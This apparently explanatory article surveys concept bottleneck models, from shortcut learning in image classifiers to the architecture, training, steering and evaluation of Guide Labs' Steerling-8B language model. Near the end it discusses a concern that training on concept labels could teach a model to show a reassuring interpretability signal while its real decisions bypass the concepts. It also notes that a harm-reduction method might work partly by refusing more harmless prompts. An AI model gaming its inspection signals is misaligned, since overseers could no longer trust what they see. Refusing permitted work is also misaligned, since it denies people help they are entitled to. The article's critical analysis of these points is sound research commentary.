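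Ordinary concept bottleneck models face a further difficulty because they also learn the label predictor. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a task that asks whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training data left out every pair in which an even digit comes before an odd one. A model can then get every training label right by recording 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, and subtracting the second number from the first. The result is 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. For the missing pairs it is −1, a value that never occurs in training.

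They trained a bottleneck with different kinds of supervision and tested it on both kinds of pair. For "rule labels", they trained the label predictor on true digits paired with the correct answer.

| Supervision | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Final labels only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| With rule labels | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| With concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| With both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

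Full concept labels teach the encoder to read the digits but do not determine how the predictor uses them in unfamiliar combinations. An explanation could then describe the model's computation accurately and still reveal a rule that fails on new data. The same can happen when two concepts are strongly correlated, since the predictor can use either one and be right equally often.

On the version of this task with all kinds of pair, Bortolotti and colleagues tried three remedies that need no concept labels. These were a decoder that rebuilds the images, a penalty that encourages the model to use all its concept values, and contrastive learning, which trains the model to give altered copies of an image the same concepts. None improved the match between learned and true concepts, though contrastive learning did stop the model from merging different digits into one concept.

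### Interpretability as alignment

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso) defines interpretability as a relation between a model's variables and the concepts that a particular person understands. It illustrates this with a "name transfer game", in which the person tries to give each variable a name from her own vocabulary. She can do this reliably if each variable responds to only one of her concepts, which is the alignment standard that GlanceNets aim for.

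High concept accuracy is not enough to meet this standard. The encoder that uses the head to predict the tail, for example, may give the correct "black tail" value for 98% of ordinary photographs. But the value changes when someone edits a photograph to recolour only the head, and stays the same when they recolour only the tail. Someone who saw these results would name the variable "black head". Concept accuracy measures how often a value agrees with a label in a given collection of images, while alignment depends on how the value responds when one concept changes and the rest stay fixed.

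Alignment also depends on the person. A variable that separates red bellies from rufous ones might make sense to an ornithologist but not to the crowdworkers who labelled the bird photographs. A false name can mislead even when the variable is completely consistent. Bortolotti and colleagues' definition of a model with the intended meaning allows 0 and 1 to be swapped throughout, because a user can discover the swap and rename the values. But concept bottleneck models name their values in advance, so a user who trusts the names would misread every digit.

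Testing alignment requires images in which only one concept changes at a time. Researchers can draw such images of triangles and squares, but for photographs they need careful editing or a good image generator. Some concepts also can't be changed alone. For example, narrowing the joint space in an x-ray means moving the bones.

### Equally accurate models that use different concepts

Even if every concept value has the right meaning, the training data may support several explanations for the same label. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*. A "Rashomon set" contains all models whose loss is within a small tolerance of a reference model's. Feng and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.03 for the task and concept errors combined, or roughly 1.5 percentage points on each.

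Feng and colleagues trained ten bottleneck models at once on a shared, frozen image network, each with its own small set of adjustable weights. The training loss limits the errors of the worst model and penalises similarity between the models' concept values. They then listed the ten most influential concepts in each model and counted how many different concepts appeared across the lists.

| Dataset | Ten models from different random seeds | Ten models trained to differ |
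|---|---|---|
| Animals (AwA2) | 43 | 59 |
| Birds | 51 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36 | 61 |
| Skin lesions | 36 | 57 |

If all ten models relied on the same concepts, each count would be 10. Changing only the random seed produced very different lists. Two models correctly identified a beaver and the concepts involved, but one relied mainly on what the animal lacks, such as stripes and the ability to fly, while the other relied on its chewing teeth and small size.

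Part of this variety may come from the size of the concept values. In these models, concept labels fix the sign of each value, positive if the concept is present and negative if it is absent, but leave its size largely free. Two models can therefore agree on nearly every concept while giving very different weight to each. The different lists are compatible with each model having its own kind of leakage, though Feng and colleagues did not set out to measure leakage.

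Each explanation can still be faithful to the model that produced it. But if a model bases its diagnosis on a particular feature, a doctor should not conclude that the feature is essential to the diagnosis, since an equally accurate model may hardly use it. The choice of model can also affect fairness. On celebrity photographs, the ten models were similarly accurate, but the gap between two groups in how often a model recognised true cases ranged from 0.001 to 0.059. Feng and colleagues suggest choosing the model whose concepts or fairness best suit the user.

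To help detect concepts that don't match their names, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues recommend training several neuro-symbolic models and checking whether they predict the same concepts. If models that fit the labels equally well disagree, the labels have not fixed what the concepts mean. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are right, because all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

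### How many concepts can people use?

A faithful explanation can still be too long to be useful. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) report human studies in which explanations became much less useful beyond about 32 concepts. The usual bird model has 112, and machine-generated lists can contain thousands. A list of only the most influential concepts is easier to read but can omit much of the basis for a prediction, as with the label-free models.

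Users also can't tell from a readable explanation whether a concept has the right meaning. Someone who sees "black tail: yes" next to a photograph of a black-tailed bird has no reason to suspect that the model used the head to decide. The error shows only on a bird whose head and tail don't match in the usual way, and correcting the value there fixes that one prediction without changing what the encoder has learned. Intervention experiments that take their corrections from the dataset's labels reveal little about whether people would notice such errors.

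## What happens when language models are built around named concepts?

Named concepts are harder to build into a language model than into an image classifier. An image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, and an expert can often say which concepts bear on the choice. A language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually from tens of thousands of candidates, and does so hundreds of times for a single answer. The relevant concepts change from sentence to sentence, and no list could cover everything people write about. Concepts also rarely belong to single tokens. A passage may be about state elections even though most of its words, such as "the" and "were", have nothing to do with elections.

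### Text classifiers and protein models

Classifying text is easier than generating it, because the labels are fixed. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for concepts that suit each class. They scored every training text against every concept with a sentence embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. This took about 1.6 hours for a dataset of 560,000 texts, whereas asking a language model about each of the 476 concepts in each text would have taken about 267 million queries. A pretrained language model learned to reproduce the scores in a concept layer, and a sparse linear predictor computed the class from that layer.

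| Dataset | Black-box model | Concept bottleneck | Bottleneck with corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| AG News | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| DBpedia | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

The bottleneck initially lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 5.0 points, and the correction in the last column recovered nearly all of that. The correction sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT listed the concept for a class other than the text's own. A sports article, for example, keeps only its scores for sports concepts. The concept labels therefore reveal the class, as they did in VLG-CBM, so the recovered accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts' meanings matter. Sun and colleagues also built a version that generates text, and they report that it matches standard models and can detect toxic queries.

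In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) adapted their earlier concept bottleneck generative models to proteins, which a model can treat as text written in amino acids. Like some of the image models, these models include a side channel of unnamed dimensions. An extra loss penalizes the named and unnamed parts for encoding the same information. The protein model computes 718 concept values for the whole sequence, such as how strongly the protein repels water. A single linear layer then predicts each hidden amino acid from both parts.

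Building a protein language model around named concepts made its predictions slightly worse at one size and much better at another. Ismail and colleagues measured perplexity, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 33 for random guessing among the model's 33 tokens. With 150 million parameters, the concept model scored 3.20 on antibodies and a standard model scored 2.97. With 24 million, the concept model scored 4.29 and the standard model 8.20. Proteins suit the method unusually well because a program can calculate many of the concepts, such as molecular weight, exactly from the sequence, which it can't do for the topic of a paragraph.

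### How Steerling-8B computes a token

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs that applies a similar design to ordinary text. The model generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts out blank, and the model repeatedly fills in the token it can predict most confidently.

For each position, the last of its 32 layers produces a hidden state *h* of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes *h* straight to an output layer, which computes a logit for every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits *h* into three parts:

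*h* = *k* + *u* + ε.

The named part, *k*, comes from 33,732 labelled concepts. Each has a learned vector and an activation between 0 and 1, and *k* is the sum of the vectors weighted by their activations. The unnamed part, *u*, works the same way with 101,196 unlabelled concepts. The residual, ε, is what remains of *h* after subtracting *k* and *u*. In the finished model, only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones contribute at each position.

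The output layer is linear, so the logit of token *y* is also a sum of three parts:

logit = *k*·*W*ᵧ + *u*·*W*ᵧ + ε·*W*ᵧ,

where *W*ᵧ holds the output layer's weights for that token. Suppose *h* is (3, 1) and the weights for "doctor" are (2, 1), which gives a logit of 7. The concept "medicine" has an activation of 0.9 and the vector (2, 0), so the named part is (1.8, 0) and adds 3.6. If the unnamed part is (0.8, 0.6), it adds 2.2. The residual is then (0.4, 0.4) and adds the remaining 1.2.

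Training combines four losses:

1. The language-modelling loss rewards correct predictions of hidden tokens.
2. The concept loss compares the activations with the concept labels. A label covers a chunk of text and does not say which token expresses the concept, so training first computes the probability that the concept appears at least once, 1 − ∏(1 − *k*ₜ). Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give 0.64.
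3. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to supply whatever the correct named concepts leave out of *h*.
4. The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts.

Early in training, the developers replaced the predicted named part with one built from the true labels, which keeps the language-modelling loss from pushing extra information into the activations. They reduced this to half the time during pretraining and to zero by the end of a shorter second stage (mid-training). When a smaller test model had to rely on its own concept predictions too early, its concept vectors matched their names much less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. The developers also randomly dropped the residual during training so that the model would rely on it less.

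### Where the concepts come from

People could not label a corpus of more than a trillion tokens, so the developers built an automated system called Atlas. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, with a target length of 150 tokens for most text. A language model tagged each chunk, which produced about 14 million different tags. The developers grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller network learned to assign the resulting concepts, along with 126 labels for tone and other categories, and applied them to about 11 billion chunks.

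These labels are approximate. A language model rated how clearly the assigned concepts appeared in new chunks, and the average was 2.94 on a scale where 3 means "moderately present". In checks on smaller samples, people's scores tended to be about 0.4 points higher than the language model's. If the labels contain systematic errors, Steerling-8B can learn those errors under the concepts' names, as image models do with machine-made labels.

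The developers also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest lift,

lift(*w*, *c*) = P(*w*|*c*) / P(*w*),

which is how much more common a word is in text with the concept than in text generally. If "ballot" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about state elections and 0.002% of all words, its lift is 100. Nine people saw only these lists and tried to name each concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and that they were incoherent or noisy in 17%.

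Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names of similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or lower. Atlas's names therefore usually suit the text they describe. But the study covered about 0.1% of the library and did not involve Steerling-8B, so it can't show whether the model's activations represent the same concepts.

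### Suppressing and amplifying a concept

The simplest way to suppress a concept is to set its activation to zero and leave everything else unchanged. In the example, removing "medicine" lowers the logit of "doctor" from 7 to 3.4. The developers use a more forceful procedure. To amplify a concept, they add a multiple of its vector to the hidden states of the blank positions, starting at a chosen layer, so that later layers can respond to it. To suppress one, they subtract the vector in the same way and also lower the logits of the tokens it favours:

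new logit = old logit − *s* × max(0, *a*ᵥ),

where *a*ᵥ is how much the concept's vector raises the logit of token *v*, and *s* sets the strength. The maximum prevents a side effect. With plain subtraction, suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" raised the logits of unrelated tokens that its vector disfavours, such as "breakpoints".

This kind of steering did not work reliably after pretraining. The developers tried to amplify 72 randomly chosen concepts and had a language model score the results from 0 to 2. The concept's presence averaged 1.07 with steering and 0.91 when the prompt named and described the concept instead, but text quality was 0.97 with steering and 1.59 with the prompt. Steering also failed on less common concepts, and about a third never activated at any strength.

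The developers concluded that the model's training had never included injected vectors, so they added four short phases to mid-training that trained the model to activate an injected concept and favour that concept's characteristic words. Presence rose to 1.25 and quality to 1.06. Their harmonic mean, which penalises a low score on either, was 1.148. Prompting the earlier version of the model had scored 1.156, so steering now roughly matched a plain instruction. Steering had been unreliable before these phases even though each logit was already an exact sum of concept contributions.

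In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs used concept control to reduce harmful answers by suppressing selected concepts and copying the activations of the reply "I cannot help with that" onto harmful prompts. The share of test prompts that produced a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than a different 8-billion-parameter model achieved after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. Copying a whole pattern of activations could work even if the individual concepts had the wrong names, so this result is better evidence that the method controls the model's behavior than that the names are correct. A model can also produce fewer harmful answers by refusing more prompts of all kinds, so the effect on harmless prompts matters too.

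### What the concepts cost

To measure how much the concept module raised loss, the developers trained four families of smaller models. Two families predicted text from left to right and two filled in blanks, and one family of each type had the module. The developers estimated the lowest loss each family could reach at each computing budget. They found that the module raised this loss by a small amount that did not grow with scale.

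The developers describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50. The budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. As compute increased, loss fell faster for the concept models than for the models without concepts. The developers attribute this to a handicap in the smallest models, where the concept module made up about 89% of all parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B.

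The developers then used the small concept models to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, which they trained with about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these models. They predicted 2.61 nats per token (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms), and the actual loss was 2.72. The model therefore gave the correct tokens roughly 10% less probability than predicted, on a geometric average. This suggests that the loss of a concept model is fairly predictable, but the comparison does not measure how much the concepts raise the loss. Measuring that would require an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data.

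The comparison with other groups' models is less controlled. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives these averages over seven benchmarks:

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
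| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the other six models. It beats two older models that used about twice as much compute, but LLaDA, which also fills in blanks, scored 10 points higher with a similar amount of compute. The gap was wider after all the models were trained to follow instructions: Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of benchmarks, while five of its peers averaged 45.4.

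The concept module may not be the main cause of these gaps. The developers acknowledge that they pretrained on too little mathematics and code. They also hid too many tokens late in pretraining, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Mid-training repaired much of this damage.

The developers found that removing the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters clearly hurt its performance, so they kept it. Without the residual, loss was much higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, levelled off at about 31%, against 36% with the residual and 25% for guessing. The small offset in the scaling study therefore applies to a design that lets any information bypass the concepts, and a strict bottleneck would perform worse.

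### Four measures of interpretability

The developers tracked four measures as Steerling-8B passed through pretraining, mid-training and instruction tuning:

| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
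| Known concept alignment, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Concept loss measures how well the activations predict the labels of new text. A value of 0.002 is weak evidence of accurate prediction because nearly every concept is absent from any given chunk. In one test, Atlas assigned about eight concepts per chunk. A model that gave each of the 33,732 concepts a probability of 8/33,732, regardless of the text, would score about 0.0022. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a more informative measure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts.

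Independence loss, which measures linear dependence between the named and unnamed parts, rose by 85% during instruction tuning. The two parts therefore shared more information, so suppressing a named concept may leave related information in the unnamed part. This could happen even when the loss is low, because nonlinear dependence could remain.

Concept contribution is the share of a logit that comes from the concept module:

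(|*k*·*W*ᵧ| + |*u*·*W*ᵧ|) / (|*k*·*W*ᵧ| + |*u*·*W*ᵧ| + |ε·*W*ᵧ|).

After instruction tuning, the module supplied about 89% and the residual about 11%. The 89% combines named and unnamed concepts, so the named ones could have supplied nearly all of it or almost none. Taking absolute values can also understate the residual's importance. If the named part adds 6, the unnamed part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 92%, yet the residual equals half of the final logit of 2.

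Known concept alignment measures whether each concept's vector makes suitable words more likely. A language model is given the tokens whose logits the vector raises most and rates how well they match the concept's name. A score of 4 means that most of the tokens fit, so an average of 3.81 is fairly good, though some concepts may be badly matched. The measure also doesn't test when a concept activates, so a concept could make "ballot" and "senate" more likely but activate in passages about sport.

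In the scaling study, all four measures improved with compute, and the developers conclude that larger models become easier to understand. Their predictions for Steerling-8B were close on three measures, but the prediction for the fourth, independence loss, depended heavily on the method. A curve based on compute alone predicted 2.16, so the actual value after mid-training, 1.55, looks better than expected. It looks much worse than expected against the 0.62 predicted by a curve that also accounted for model size and the amount of data.

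### Does an exact sum make the explanation faithful?

The three parts add up exactly to the logit because of how the developers define the residual. They would do so for any concepts, including meaningless ones. Renaming the "medicine" concept to "tourism" in the earlier example would not change the 3.6 it adds to the logit of "doctor".

The residual also compensates for mistakes in the activations. If the network had given "medicine" an activation of 0 instead of 0.9, the residual would be (2.2, 0.4) and would add 4.8 instead of 1.2, so the logit would still be 7. The output therefore depends only on *h*, whatever the concept activations are, unless someone removes the residual or edits the activations while holding the residual fixed.

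The best evidence that the concept module matters is therefore a test in which Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished model. This had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the named and unnamed concepts together must contain most of the information the output layer needs. Most of that information could still come from the unnamed concepts, since they are trained to rebuild whatever the named concepts leave out.

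The concept module's position also limits what it can explain, because it comes after all 32 layers, which may already have determined the next token without using the named concepts. Suppose the model is completing a sum and "arithmetic" is strongly active. That concept may explain why the next token is a digit, but not why it is a 7 rather than an 8. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that many concept models for text rely on explicit concept lists or a single concept stage near the output, so the same limit applies beyond Steerling-8B.

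A short forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the signal that people use to inspect it. This can teach the model to produce a reassuring signal without changing how it works. The post warns that the model could look interpretable even if the listed concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. That is a fair concern about ordinary predictions, because the residual cancels out any error in the activations and the earlier layers may not use the concepts. The warning is too strong for edits, since changing a concept can change the output.

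The developers respond to the broader worry by pointing to weaknesses in the alternative, searching a finished model for concepts. They cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds find different features, and that random autoencoders can match trained ones on some tests. Fixing the concept list before training gives every model the same vocabulary, but models can still use it differently. Feng and colleagues' equally accurate image models, for example, relied on different concepts from a shared list.

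*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* distinguishes a concept's use from its meaning, with the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The concept's stated contribution to the logit would be exactly right, but its label would be incomplete. The developers also say they claim only that the model supports specific kinds of explanation, not that the whole model is understandable.

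Guide Labs itself produced the main evidence for Steerling-8B, including the scaling study, the steering scores and the study of concept names. But the company has released the base model's weights, so outside researchers can check several of its claims. They could calculate the contributions of the named and unnamed concepts separately for any text, or edit a passage to change one concept at a time and see whether only the matching activation changes.
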